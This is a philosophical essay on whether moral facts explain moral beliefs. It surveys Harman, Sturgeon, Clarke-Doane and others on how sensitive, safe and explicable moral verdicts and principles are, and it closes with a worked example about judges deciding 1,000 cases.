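Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, imagines someone who rounds a corner and sees young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. The onlooker sees at once that this is wrong, without needing to work it out. Harman calls any immediate judgement of this kind an observation, and asks what explains the onlooker's judgement.

Harman compares the onlooker with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training partly explains this thought, but it is also reasonable to assume that a proton really did cause the trail, which reflected light into the physicist's eye. If the training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence that a proton had passed.

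To explain the onlooker's thought, we have to assume that the onlooker has a certain moral outlook, and perhaps that the children really are burning a cat. Harman sees no need to assume that burning the cat is wrong. A moral principle might explain why the act is wrong, but the act's wrongness does not seem to affect the onlooker's eyes or brain.

Harman considers one possible exception. Suppose the children burn the cat *because* doing so is wrong. Then the wrongness seems to explain the act and, indirectly, the onlooker's thought. Harman replies that the children's belief that the act is wrong explains why they do it, and that its actual wrongness seems to have nothing to do with it.

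### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

In 1985 Nicholas Sturgeon proposed a test for this kind of irrelevance. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would still have obtained if the assumption had been false. So we should ask whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had not been acting wrongly.

Sturgeon (2006), in *Moral Explanations Defended*, answers that the onlooker might well not have believed the act was wrong if it had not been. The act is wrong because it is "intense and pointless cruelty to an innocent victim", so it would have had to lack that feature not to be wrong. In Pomona College's course notes, *Reply to Harman* (2021), the children pet the cat instead of burning it, and nobody thinks that is wrong.

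MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* includes two more of Sturgeon's examples. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led him to order the extermination of the Jews. He would not have given the order, and people would probably not have judged him depraved. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

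Harman may instead have been asking what the onlooker would believe if the children did exactly what they did, with the same motives and the same effect on the cat, but it was not wrong. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker might still condemn them. But he points out that the physicist's belief would also stay the same if physics were equally mistaken. If vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who believed current theory would still see the trail and think, "There goes a proton."

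This is a good reply to Harman's comparison. If the physicist may rely on physical theory to say what would have happened without the proton, the onlooker may rely on a moral outlook to say what would have happened without the wrongness. Both answers require the background views to be roughly true, which is a large assumption in the moral case.

### Dependence without explanation

According to Sturgeon, Harman replied in 1986 that the counterfactual could be true even if wrongness had no influence on the onlooker, and Judith Jarvis Thomson made the same objection in 1996. Wrongness might be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that an act's other features determine whether it is wrong, but its wrongness has no effects of its own. Even so, if the act had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel, and the absence of cruelty would be enough to change the onlooker's mind.

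In an example from a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Alice kept her word when that wasn't easy, which led Charles to believe that she was good. Suppose that if she had not been good, she would have broken her word, and Charles would not have admired her. His belief then depends on her goodness. But her keeping her word already explains his belief, so her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation.

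Zangwill (2006), in *Moral Epistemology and the Because Constraint*, accepts that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, but denies that moral facts ever cause people's beliefs about them. He thinks Sturgeon's counterfactuals are a poor guide, because "not every counterfactual signifies a causal relationship". He argues instead from how people come to know moral facts. Someone can recognise water or a snail without knowing what it is made of, but it would be irresponsible to judge that Billy is bad without any idea why. Zangwill compares morality to a London double-decker bus, where the only way to the upper deck is from the ground floor. People first notice an act's natural features and then judge its moral status from them.

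Sturgeon replies first that the argument would also make pain epiphenomenal. Most philosophers who think that a person's physical state fixes whether they are in pain still believe that pain makes people wince. His second reply is that explanations that supposedly avoid moral facts often rely on them. "Pointless" means something like "lacking any point that could justify it", and "innocent" means "having done nothing to deserve this". Even "the soldiers seized farmland" does not replace "the government was unjust", because soldiers can seize land as part of a just land reform.

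These replies help naturalists such as Sturgeon, who think that moral properties are natural and can have effects like any others, but they don't help robust realists. As Schechter points out, robust realists will say that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his behaviour, and that calling him depraved is shorthand for these traits. They should therefore concede to Harman that wrongness does not cause the onlooker's thought.

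Sturgeon thinks this concession has an absurd result, and illustrates it with the conductor Arturo Toscanini. According to the critic Joseph Horowitz, Toscanini was a great conductor, but his greatness was no part of why many Americans believed he was. They believed it because of skilful promotion, his opposition to fascism and a culturally insecure public's longing for an Old World hero. Sturgeon says that Zangwill's view puts everyone in the same position about every moral fact. But on Horowitz's account, the publicity would have persuaded people even if Toscanini had conducted rather worse. The onlooker, by contrast, responds to the cruelty that makes the act wrong, and would not have condemned the children if they had been petting the cat instead.

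A belief can also be reasonable when the fact it concerns does not explain it. Killoren quotes an example from the philosophers Korman and Locke, in which someone sees a fire in the fireplace and concludes that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The fire explains both the smoke and the belief, but the smoke does not explain the belief. Similarly, the cruelty in Harman's example causes the onlooker's thought and, together with a moral principle, makes the act wrong, though it does not *cause* the wrongness as fire causes smoke. McGrath (2021) likewise argues in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation* that evidence for a claim need not be something the claim explains. If so, people may be able to test moral principles against the world even if moral facts explain none of their observations.

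### Clarke-Doane's argument

Clarke-Doane uses Sturgeon's counterfactual without claiming that moral facts explain moral beliefs. He is replying to philosophers who think that if moral facts don't explain our moral beliefs, we would have held those beliefs even if they had been false. His counterexample is the belief that the invasion of Iraq was wrong. In steps, the argument is:

1. Suppose that the invasion had not been wrong.
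2. The nearest possible worlds where it was not wrong have the same basic moral principles as ours.
3. So in those worlds the invasion differs from the actual one in some non-moral respect.
4. People who judge the invasion notice this difference.
5. So they do not believe that it was wrong.

If the argument works, verdicts and moral facts vary together. Sturgeon wanted to show more than this, but it is all that sensitivity requires, so the belief is sensitive. A robust realist can therefore accept the argument and still say that moral facts cause nothing.

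Step 1 is unproblematic. Step 3 follows from step 2, because the same principles and the same non-moral facts would yield the same verdict. The claims left to examine are the one about the nearest worlds in step 2 and those about the judge in steps 4 and 5.

### Which worlds are nearest?

If moral principles are true in every possible world, step 2 is trivial. Clarke-Doane thinks the argument also works if the principles are metaphysically contingent, because they "presumably" still hold in the nearest worlds where the invasion was not wrong. He says the same about worlds that are only conceptually possible, which include any situation we can intelligibly imagine.

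To see what this assumes, suppose that moral principles are contingent, and compare two worlds where the invasion was not wrong. In World A, our principles hold, but Iraq was about to launch a terrible attack that only an invasion could have stopped. In World B, every order, death and motive is the same as in ours, but a different principle holds, and it permits such invasions. People in World B have the same evidence and brains as we do, so they still think the invasion was wrong. If World B is nearer to ours than World A, the belief is insensitive.

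David Lewis's account of nearness gives great weight to a perfect match of particular facts over a large region, but even more to avoiding large and widespread violations of the laws of nature. If moral principles deserve similar treatment to those laws, World A is nearer than World B. World B changes a principle about war, and so changes the moral status of every war the principle covers, in every century, while World A requires only a different history leading up to one war. If we left moral principles out of the ranking, World B would come first, because it matches our world in every non-moral fact.

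Rosen's normative necessity does not quite settle the question, because it covers only changes in the *non-normative* facts, and "suppose the invasion had not been wrong" is a moral supposition. Ordinary usage better supports step 2. When people say that an act would not have been wrong if things had been different, they usually mention consent, a threat, or a better motive rather than a change in moral principles. Clarke-Doane's assumption therefore seems reasonable, though a defender of contingent principles could reject it without contradiction.

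The philosopher Michael Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people would think and act the same way in both. He may be right, but this does not show that the belief about Iraq is insensitive, because Ruse holds the non-moral facts fixed and removes morality altogether, whereas Clarke-Doane supposes only that one invasion was not wrong.

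### Would the judge's verdict change?

Even if the invasion would have been different, a judge might not have cared about the difference. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a judge who hates children and assumes that any child having fun must be doing something wrong. This judge correctly condemns the children who burn the cat, but would also have condemned them for petting it. Sturgeon accepts that in this case the wrongness of the act does not help explain the verdict. He thinks it is usually an empirical question whether a given person's verdicts would have changed, and that in general they would have.

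Zangwill is less confident. Sturgeon had written that "we" would probably not have believed Hitler depraved if he hadn't been, and Zangwill asks whether "we" includes Germans of the pre-war years. He says the truth of the counterfactual depends on people's background moral commitments. A pacifist who opposes every war would have condemned the invasion of Iraq in World A too. So if the invasion was in fact wrong but pacifism is incorrect, the pacifist's verdict is true but insensitive. If pacifism is correct, the invasion was not permissible in World A either.

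Other judges have the right moral commitments but cannot see the change that makes an act wrong. Suppose a host pours a guest some lemonade, and an onlooker correctly thinks the host is doing nothing wrong. But the host hates the guest and came very close to adding a tasteless poison. In the nearest world where serving the drink is wrong, the poison is in the lemonade. The onlooker sees the same friendly gesture there and still approves. The onlooker knows that poisoning guests is wrong, but the verdict is insensitive because nothing visible has changed.

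The result may be different if the host is fond of the guest and there is no poison in the house. Then perhaps the nearest way for the host to do wrong is to serve the drink with a cruel remark, which the onlooker would hear and condemn. The onlooker is no more perceptive than before, so whether the verdict is sensitive depends partly on what else could easily have happened.

It isn't enough, then, that the onlooker would notice *most* changes to the drink. Let W be "serving the drink is wrong", D "the contents of the glass are different" and N "the onlooker notices", and let □→ stand for "if it had been that …, it would have been that …". Suppose the hostile host had also nearly poured milk instead of lemonade. Then these are both true:

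- W □→ D. If serving the drink had been wrong, the contents would have been different, because of the poison.
- D □→ N. If the contents had been different, the onlooker would have noticed, because the glass would most likely have held milk.

But W □→ N is false, because the onlooker would not have noticed the poison. On Lewis's account, chaining counterfactuals like this is not generally valid. Step 4 of Clarke-Doane's argument therefore has to be about the particular difference that would have made the invasion permissible, and general alertness to differences between wars does not guarantee that step.

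Hidden facts can also make a true condemnation insensitive. Suppose the embezzling manager and the client often made agreements by phone and kept no record. The nearest world where the manager does nothing wrong may be one where the client agreed during a call. The auditor would find the same records there and still condemn the manager. If the client always put instructions in writing, the auditor would find the client's written agreement and withdraw the charge.

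The failure lies in the factual premise of the verdict, so it is not a special problem for moral realism. The onlooker's belief that the lemonade is safe to drink is insensitive for the same reason, and nobody concludes that facts about safety are mysterious. But Clarke-Doane's claim does need a qualification, because a judge's verdicts vary with the moral facts only as far as the judge can detect the non-moral facts that make the moral difference.

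A judge can also have an excellent record without meeting this condition. If a host serves a thousand drinks, one of them poisoned, and a guard approves them all, the guard is right 999 times, far more often than random verdicts would be. Yet the guard would have approved each of those 999 drinks even if it had been poisoned. So a judge can be reliable in Schechter's sense, which concerns the share of actual beliefs that are true, without being counterfactually reliable about cases.

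Flagrant wrongs are often easier to track than marginal ones. On a deliberately crude principle, a war is wrong if it kills more people than it saves. If a war kills 60,000 people and saves 10,000, it could have been permissible only if the balance had shifted by 50,000 lives, and newspapers would probably have reported a change that large. If it kills 10,100 and saves 10,000, the balance needed to shift by only 100 lives, and probably nobody would have noticed. An act that is wrong for several independent reasons is also easier to track, because all those reasons would have to disappear before it became permissible, and a judge has several chances to notice.

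How sensitive people's verdicts are to the moral facts depends partly on which moral principles are true. If an invasion is wrong because a government lied to start it, investigators may be able to find documents that show this. If it is wrong because it produces less net pleasure than some alternative, whether it is wrong depends on all its effects, including those on people not yet born. A small change in those effects could make the invasion permissible without leaving any trace that people judging it today could detect.

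## What can it mean to be reliable about principles that could not have been false?

We can test an auditor's verdict on the embezzling manager by asking what the auditor would have thought if the client had agreed to the transfer. A belief in a principle is harder to test this way. If causing gratuitous harm is wrong in every possible world, there is no world where it is permissible in which to check what people believe. Some philosophers conclude that true beliefs in principles pass the test automatically. Others look beyond what is metaphysically possible, or ask whether people could easily have believed something else. Still others stop comparing worlds and ask what explains the match between people's actual beliefs and the truth.

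### A test that every true principle passes

A belief in a moral principle is sensitive if people would not have held it had the principle been false. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is trivially true if no possible world fits its supposition. One such counterfactual is "if gratuitous harm had not been wrong, people would not have believed that it was." Clarke-Doane concludes that beliefs in basic moral principles are sensitive, provided that the principles are true and necessary.

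This success means very little, because calling a belief in a principle sensitive, in this sense, adds nothing to calling it true. "If gratuitous harm had not been wrong, people would *still* have believed that it was" has the same impossible antecedent, so it is trivially true as well. Even the person who decided by tossing a coin that 223 is prime has a sensitive belief. More generally, if a claim is either true in every world or false in every world, a belief in it is sensitive exactly when it is true. A true belief passes trivially, while a false one fails because the nearest world where it is false is our own, where the person believes it.

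The same test is demanding for verdicts, and the pacifist's verdict on Iraq can be true and still fail it. So on this reading of "reliable", it is easier to be reliable about the principles of ethics than about a single war. This suggests that people mean something else by "reliable" when they ask how anyone could be reliable about principles.

The result also depends on two assumptions, the first being that people's moral beliefs are mostly true. Baras, in *No Need to Get Up from the Armchair*, points out that if we set all our moral beliefs aside, infinitely many consistent moral outlooks have a similar claim to be correct. The chance that ours is the right one would then be tiny, and we should conclude that most of our moral beliefs are false and so insensitive. But that argument applies to verdicts as well as principles, and debunkers usually want to make the subtler point that even if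 our moral beliefs were true, they would be true only by luck.

The other assumption is that principles are metaphysically necessary. Fine and Rosen reject it, holding that there are possible worlds where gratuitous harm is not wrong. Baras argues that the nearest of these worlds differ from ours only morally, because robust realists think that a change in the pure moral facts would not change any natural facts. People in those worlds have the same brains and beliefs as we do. So a realist who gives up metaphysical necessity to avoid unexplained connections between moral and natural facts can no longer say that beliefs in principles are trivially sensitive.

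### Imagining that the principles were different

Many debunkers think metaphysical necessity is irrelevant. We can understand the supposition that gratuitous harm is not wrong, even if it could not really have been true. In a passage Clarke-Doane quotes, Street says that, as a purely conceptual matter, "normative truths might be anything". In a 2012 article, Clarke-Doane offered disagreement as evidence for this kind of conceptual possibility. If competent speakers disagree about a moral claim but agree that there are some moral truths, we can probably make sense of the claim being true and of it being false.

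Beliefs in principles seem to fail this version of the test. If Street is right about natural selection, people would have come to believe that parents have a special duty to look after their children even if parents had no such duty. In 2001 Joyce made a broader comparison between a world with real moral requirements and a world with none, and held that natural selection would lead people in both to make moral judgements.

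Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, observe that Joyce's comparison is closer to scepticism about the external world than to a test of sensitivity. If there had been no truths about physical objects, as in a lifelong hallucination, people would still have believed that they had hands. To test whether my belief that I have hands is sensitive, we should suppose only that I lack hands, perhaps because of an accident. To test a moral belief fairly, we should likewise suppose that it alone is false.

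Case verdicts appear to pass the fair test, if Clarke-Doane is right that the nearest conceivable worlds where the invasion of Iraq was not wrong keep our moral principles. Baras suggests the opposite. If we are insensitive to pure moral facts, and every other moral fact rests partly on them, then it seems that we are insensitive to the others too. (The paper he wrote with Clarke-Doane sides with Clarke-Doane on this point.)

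The inference from principles to verdicts does not always hold. Suppose a teacher counts seven pupils in a room and concludes that the number of pupils is prime. That conclusion is true partly because 7 is prime. If we can make sense of 7 not being prime, the teacher would presumably still have believed that it was. But if the number of *pupils* had not been prime, that would have been because a pupil was missing or an extra one had turned up, and the teacher would have counted six or eight. So the belief about the pupils is sensitive even though the belief about 7 is not. Similarly, a verdict can be sensitive even when the principle it depends on is not, because a change in the principle is not the nearest way for the verdict to be false.

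Clarke-Doane's main objection to the conceptual version of the test is that beliefs about rocks fail it too. Some ontologists, who study what exists, hold that particles arranged in the shape of a rock never compose a rock. Their view may be false, even necessarily false, but we can understand it. If it had been true, light would have bounced off the particles in the same way, and people would still have believed in rocks. Yet Street explicitly says that the evolutionary argument does not threaten beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs.

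Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, gives a version about chairs, which, like the moral case, divides into a general principle and a particular judgment. "Particles arranged chairwise compose a chair" states the conditions for being a chair, as a moral principle states the conditions for being wrong. "I am sitting in a chair" is like a case verdict. If it had been false, I would probably have been standing, and I would have known. Clarke-Doane argues that if ordinary beliefs about chairs survive the insensitivity of the general belief, ordinary moral verdicts do too.

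A debunker could reply that we should be less confident that chairs exist. Doubt about chairs is easier to accept than doubt about morality, since people who doubt that the particles compose a chair can still sit on them, while people who doubt that suffering is bad may lose their reason to prevent it. But the reply gives up the claim that the problem is special to morality. On this view, beliefs about what makes something a chair fail for the same reason as beliefs about what makes something wrong, and so, it seems, do beliefs about which brain states are accompanied by pain.

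### Can moral facts differ on their own?

Leng, in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume’s Principle*, argues that debunkers have not described a coherent supposition. Leng starts with a question Clarke-Doane asked in 2012 about what it would have been useful to believe if 1 + 1 had equalled 0. If there was exactly one lion behind bush A and exactly one behind bush B, an ancestor who inferred that there were no lions would have walked out and been eaten. So it would have been useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, even if this was false of the numbers themselves.

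Leng replies that nothing could count as the numbers unless it obeyed Hume's Principle, which says that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired one to one. This principle ties facts about numbers to facts about groups of lions. So if 1 + 1 had equalled 0, as far as we can make sense of that supposition, one lion and another lion would have made no lions, and it would have been safe to walk out.

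No such formula links moral facts to natural ones, because competent people disagree about every candidate. But many philosophers, including Swinburne, think that supervenience itself is a conceptual truth. If so, imagining different moral facts also means imagining different natural facts. Leng concludes that debunkers can't simply assume that evolution would have gone the same way in the imagined world.

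It may seem that moral disagreement refutes this. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about all the natural facts, and each should admit that the other might be right. Leng answers by separating two suppositions:

- The moral facts are different from what we *take* them to be.
- The moral facts are different from what they *are*.

Disagreement shows that we can suppose that the true moral principles are not the ones we accept without supposing any change in the natural facts, since that is just to suppose that we are mistaken. But sensitivity is about whether our beliefs would have been different if the true principles, whatever they are, had been different.

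Leng concedes that we cannot tell from supervenience alone which natural facts would have to be different. It is consistent with supervenience that children's lives might have been worthless if some distant particle had been spinning the other way. That would not have affected evolution, and parents would still have loved their children. But realists do not think that moral status depends on distant particles, and are more likely to think that it depends on such things as the capacity to suffer or to act for reasons. A world where children's lives did not matter would then be one where children could do neither, and evolution would have been very different there.

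This is a good defence of the belief that children's lives matter, but that belief is partly about what children are like. The imagined world has different children but the same principle that beings who can suffer matter. Leng's argument therefore supports the sensitivity of beliefs that depend on contingent facts, much as Clarke-Doane's argument about Iraq does. It does not address the supposition that the principle itself is false. A pure principle does not depend on natural facts, so no natural difference could make it false. If every conceivable moral difference requires a natural one, perhaps we cannot conceive of a different principle, except in the sense that we might be mistaken about the actual one. Belief in the principle would then be trivially sensitive again.

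### Could people easily have believed other principles?

Safety is a more useful test for beliefs in principles. A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have gone wrong on the matter. A verdict can be unsafe because the facts could easily have been different without the judge noticing, as with the hostile host who nearly poisoned the lemonade. A necessarily true principle could not have been false, so a belief in it can be unsafe only if people could easily have believed something else.

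Darwin thought that our moral beliefs might have been different. If people had been reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Clarke-Doane points out that a realist should not worry that these people would have been mistaken, since that follows from the view that moral truths do not depend on our beliefs. To show that our beliefs are unsafe, Darwin's example would have to show that we could *easily* have been like bees. That is doubtful, since our ape ancestors would have had to change a great deal to evolve a social life like that of hive-bees.

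Street's version of the evolutionary argument even suggests that some moral beliefs are safe. According to Street, natural selection made people very likely to value their children's survival, whether or not it really was valuable. If the belief that it is valuable is necessarily true, and people could hardly have avoided holding it, they could not easily have been wrong.

Clarke-Doane also puts this in terms of objective probability. Let p be a true basic principle and B the claim that people believe it. Then Pr(p) = 1, because p is necessary. If evolution made the belief almost inevitable, Pr(B) is close to 1. So Pr(p and B), the probability that p is true and people believe it, is also close to 1.

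The calculation also shows that the connection between belief and fact affects the probability of a true verdict, but not the probability of a true belief in a necessary principle. If p is a necessary principle, Pr(p) = 1, so Pr(p and B) is equal to Pr(B) whether or not the belief has any connection to the fact. Now suppose that p is the claim that a certain war is wrong, and that Pr(p) and Pr(B) are both 0.6. Then Pr(p and B) could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how closely people's verdict follows the facts.

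Even if a few core moral beliefs are safe, the rest may not be. Evolution may explain why nearly everyone values their children, but it gives much less support to any particular view about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, in a passage that Clarke-Doane and Baras quote, say that competition between cultural groups has produced different moral systems that can each hold a society together. If a society could easily have adopted another of these systems, its members could easily have believed different principles, and some of those beliefs would have been false. Clarke-Doane accepts that such a cultural history could undermine moral beliefs.

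A belief can also be unsafe because the same method could easily have produced a false belief about something similar. Clarke-Doane and Baras give the example of Jan, who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. The computer got stuck ten numbers ago and has labeled every number prime since then, but all ten happened to be prime. None of them could have been composite, and the stuck computer could not easily have labeled them composite. Jan's beliefs are still unsafe, because Jan could easily have entered a composite number and believed that it was prime.

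The same thing can happen with moral principles. Suppose a child accepts every rule in an old household manual, including the rule that cruelty to animals is wrong. That rule could not have been false, and perhaps every manual of the period contained it. But if the manual also contains the rule that wives must obey their husbands, the child's method of accepting every rule leads to false beliefs about similar matters, and the belief about cruelty is unsafe. So we have to look at a believer's other principles to decide whether their belief in one principle is safe. Nobody has a precise account of which principles are similar enough to count, or of how broadly to describe the method, and Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have none.

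### A match that calls for explanation

Schechter's sense of "reliable", which requires only that people's actual beliefs be mostly true, is common. Dogramaci (2016) uses the word this way in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability* and finds the same usage in Field, Enoch and Kieran Setiya. This kind of reliability is a pattern across many principles in the actual world, so no single principle can exhibit it. The pattern can be surprising even if each principle is necessary.

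Suppose someone has a view about each of twenty controversial moral principles and is right about at least nineteen. Someone tossing a coin for each principle would do this well about once in 50,000 attempts. This success would still need explaining even if the true principles could not have been false. If a pupil correctly sorted twenty large numbers into primes and composites without doing any arithmetic, we would want to know how, and we would not be satisfied to hear that the primes were necessarily prime.

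It is also not enough to explain the beliefs and the truths separately. Allan Gibbard calls such an explanation a *trivial vindication*. It lists some moral claims, asserts that they are true, and adds a causal story about why people believe them. Any set of beliefs could be vindicated this way, including the pupil's. Dogramaci agrees that this explains very little, but argues that if we set the standard high enough to rule out every explanation of our moral reliability, we will also be unable to explain why our inferences from past to future are reliable.

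Part of the match between people's verdicts about cases and the moral facts is easy to explain. People can often tell whether someone is in pain or lying, because pain and lies affect what they see and hear. Baras grants that we can be causally sensitive in this way to the facts that help make particular acts wrong, but thinks this makes little progress, since every such act is wrong partly because of a pure moral fact. That seems too pessimistic if the question is why someone's verdicts *change* correctly from case to case, because what they see and hear may explain the changes. If the question is why the verdicts are correct at all, the explanation also has to cover the principles.

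Matthew Bedke's notion of *obliviousness* is meant to capture what is wrong with an unexplained match. As Leng reports, Bedke (2014) says that a belief that P, based on some justification, is oblivious to the facts if three things would still be so were P not the case:

1. The person would believe that P.
2. The person would have the same justification for it.
3. The same causes would explain both the belief and the justification.

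This resembles a demanding version of sensitivity, but "were P not the case" here refers to our own world turning out not to be as we believe it is, rather than to other possible worlds. If water turned out not to be H2O, we would have a great deal to explain, such as why so many experiments had misled chemists. According to Bedke, we would have no such difficulty if pain turned out not to be bad, because the badness of pain was never part of the explanation of why we believe that it is bad. The argument applies even if the principle is necessary, since necessary truths can also turn out not to be what we thought. Bedke made an earlier argument of this kind in 2009, which Hanna (2010), in *Cosmic Coincidence and Intuitive Non-Naturalism*, describes as an attack on the view that intuition can justify beliefs about non-natural moral facts.

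Verdicts do worse on Bedke's test than on sensitivity. Suppose that the invasion of Iraq turns out not to have been wrong. We may have been badly misinformed about the war, in which case we have a lot of misleading evidence to explain. Or we may have been right about the facts of the war but wrong about which wars are permissible, in which case there is nothing further to explain. Sensitivity lets us ignore this second possibility because worlds with different moral principles are further away. Bedke's test does not rank worlds by distance, so it gives us no obvious reason to ignore it. Verdicts therefore seem to be oblivious to mistakes of principle, though not to mistakes of fact.

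Leng worries that this makes obliviousness too common. Suppose that particles arranged rockwise turn out not to compose rocks. We could still easily explain why people believed in rocks, so that belief is oblivious too. Leng thinks that Bedke is now in effect asking for an explanation that connects beliefs to the facts, and no longer asking whether beliefs vary with the facts.

### Is a safe and sensitive belief good enough?

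Clarke-Doane and Baras think that an explanatory connection has no importance of its own. If I learn that my belief that there is water in my glass came from a hallucination, I should give it up. They say this is because hallucinations easily produce false beliefs, so my belief is probably unsafe or insensitive. If beliefs can be safe and sensitive without an explanatory connection, as beliefs in moral principles perhaps can, they think we should not mind that the connection is missing.

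Parfit's example of a hypnotist raises some doubt about this view. The hypnotist tosses a coin to decide whether to make someone believe that incest between siblings is wrong. Learning this seems to undermine the belief, and safety explains why, since the coin could easily have landed the other way. But Baras changes the example so that neither the coin nor the hypnotist could have behaved differently, and finds the discovery just as unsettling. He and Clarke-Doane had earlier answered a similar case by describing the method more broadly, as letting a random process settle one's beliefs. That method is unsafe in general, even if this particular process had only one possible outcome. The answer is reasonable, but someone could also describe the source of moral beliefs broadly, as "whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce", and argue that those beliefs are unsafe too.

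Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, tries to settle the dispute with an example that is not about beliefs. The charges of a proton and an electron are exactly equal in size and opposite in sign. A theory could treat these charges as two separate basic laws with nothing to connect them, though real physics gives at least the outline of an explanation. On such a theory, the charges could not easily have failed to match, because that would require different laws of nature. If particles have their charges essentially, the match is metaphysically necessary, and "if the proton's charge had been different, the electron's would have been too" is trivially true. Yet the unexplained match still counts against the theory. Bhogal concludes that the unexplained match between moral beliefs and moral truths counts against robust realism in the same way, however safe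 and sensitive the beliefs may be.

The example does show that something can be necessary and still need an explanation. But physicists measured both charges and could see that they matched before they had a theory of why. Nobody has measured the moral truths independently of people's moral beliefs. A realist can therefore more easily deny that those beliefs match the truths than a physicist can deny that the charges match, but must then admit that many of the beliefs are probably false. Bhogal thinks committed realists are under pressure to do this. He applies the argument only to beliefs about necessary moral facts, and sets aside verdicts such as "Robin shouldn't have shouted at Rohan last week", which are partly about the natural world.

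| What "reliable" means | Beliefs in pure principles | Verdicts on actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive across metaphysically possible worlds | Pass trivially if the principles are true and metaphysically necessary | Pass if the judge would have noticed and responded to whatever made the moral difference |
| Sensitive across conceptually possible worlds | Fail, unless we cannot conceive of the principles being different | Pass on the same condition, if the nearest worlds keep our principles |
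| Safe | Pass if people could not easily have reached false beliefs about these or similar principles | Can fail because the beliefs, or the facts, could easily have been different |
| Mostly true in the actual world, with an explanation | Necessity does not explain the match | Perception explains part of the match, and the principles need a separate explanation |
| Not oblivious, in Bedke's sense | Fail | Fail for mistakes of principle, pass for many mistakes of fact |

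Verdicts on fully described cases belong with the principles in this table because they too are necessary if true. A reader's true verdict on the fully described embezzlement is trivially sensitive, and it is unsafe only if the reader could easily have misjudged that case or a similar one.

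## Does reliability about cases depend on having the right principles?

An auditor who reads the bank's records correctly may still misjudge the embezzling manager, for instance by thinking that stealing from the rich is always permissible. So verdicts seem to depend on principles, even though a verdict can be sensitive to the moral facts when belief in the principle behind it is not. How much verdicts depend on principles varies with the cases that come up.

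### What a correct verdict requires

Let f be the morally relevant non-moral facts of a case, and let P(f) be the verdict that follows from those facts and the true principles. The judge takes the facts to be g and reaches the verdict Q(g). Q is the pattern in how the judge moves from facts to verdicts, and the judge need not be able to state it as a principle. The judge's verdict is correct if and only if Q(g) = P(f).

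The usual way to achieve this is to have the facts right, so that g = f, and to have a pattern Q that agrees with P about them. But an error about the facts can also cancel an error in the pattern. Suppose a man kicks a dog behind a hedge. An onlooker thinks that only harm to humans is wrong, but mistakes the dog for a crawling child and condemns the kick. If kicking dogs is wrong, the verdict is true. It may even be sensitive, because if the man had patted the dog, the onlooker would have thought he was patting a child. But it is unsafe, because with a clearer view the onlooker would have approved of the kick.

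Sensitivity requires more of a judge's principles than truth does. Let f* be what the non-moral facts would have been if the act had had the opposite moral status. If the judge always knows the non-moral facts, the verdict is true when Q agrees with P about f, and it is also sensitive when Q agrees with P about f*. So the test checks the judge's principles only in the actual case and in the nearest case where the act's moral status differs.

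### One thousand cases

Suppose an act is wrong if and only if it harms a sentient being without that being's consent, and that animals never consent. A judge has perfect non-moral information but counts only harm to humans. The judge considers 1,000 cases, of which 900 involve only humans and 100 involve only animals. In 60 of the animal cases, someone harms the animal.

The judge is right about all 900 human cases. In the animal cases, the judge always concludes that nobody did anything wrong, which is true in the 40 cases without harm. That makes 940 correct verdicts.

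Those 40 verdicts are insensitive. In one of them, a farmer leads a cow through a gate without hurting it, and the judge correctly sees nothing wrong. If the farmer had done something wrong, it would have been hurting the cow, and the judge would still have seen nothing wrong. The 900 verdicts about humans are sensitive, provided that the nearest way for each act to have had a different moral status involves a difference in harm to humans.

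Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 cases involve animals, and that people harm animals in 300 of those, the same proportion as before. The same judge is right about all 500 human cases and 200 of the animal cases, or 700 in total. In general, if animal cases make up a share *a* of the total and harm occurs in a share *h* of those, the judge is right in a share 1 − *ah* of all cases, but has verdicts that are both true and sensitive in only a share 1 − *a*. If nobody ever harmed an animal, the judge would be right every time with the same false principle. How often a judge is right therefore depends on what people happen to do as well as on how the judge thinks.

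A second judge accepts the true principle with one exception, that it is permissible to harm beings from other galaxies. This judge is right in all 1,000 cases. Every verdict is also sensitive, since none of these acts could easily have had a victim from another galaxy. Counterfactuals about ordinary cases don't reveal the mistake, so finding it would require asking the judge about something like an imagined visitor from another galaxy. Which possibilities are remote depends on where the judge works. In a tax court that never hears cases about animals, the mistake of counting only harm to humans would be just as hard to detect.

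A third judge holds the true principle by luck, having tossed a coin to choose between two moral handbooks, one protecting all sentient beings and the other only humans. All 1,000 of this judge's verdicts are correct. They are also sensitive, because in the nearest world where a given act has a different moral status, the coin landed the same way and the harm is different.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct and sensitive | Is the principle true? |
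|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only humans, 100 animal cases | 940 | 900 | No |
| Counts only humans, 500 animal cases | 700 | 500 | No |
| Wrong only about beings from other galaxies | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Holds the true principle by luck | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

With 100 animal cases, the lucky judge's problem is that the 60 verdicts on acts that harmed animals are unsafe, because the judge would have approved of those acts if the coin had landed the other way. The other 940 verdicts are not unsafe in this way, because both handbooks lead to the same verdicts there. An unsafe belief in a principle makes a verdict unsafe only if the principles the judge could easily have held would lead to different verdicts on the case. On a broader definition of safety, which also counts false beliefs about similar matters, the 40 verdicts on harmless treatment of animals may be unsafe too, because the coin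 could easily have led the judge to false beliefs about other animals.

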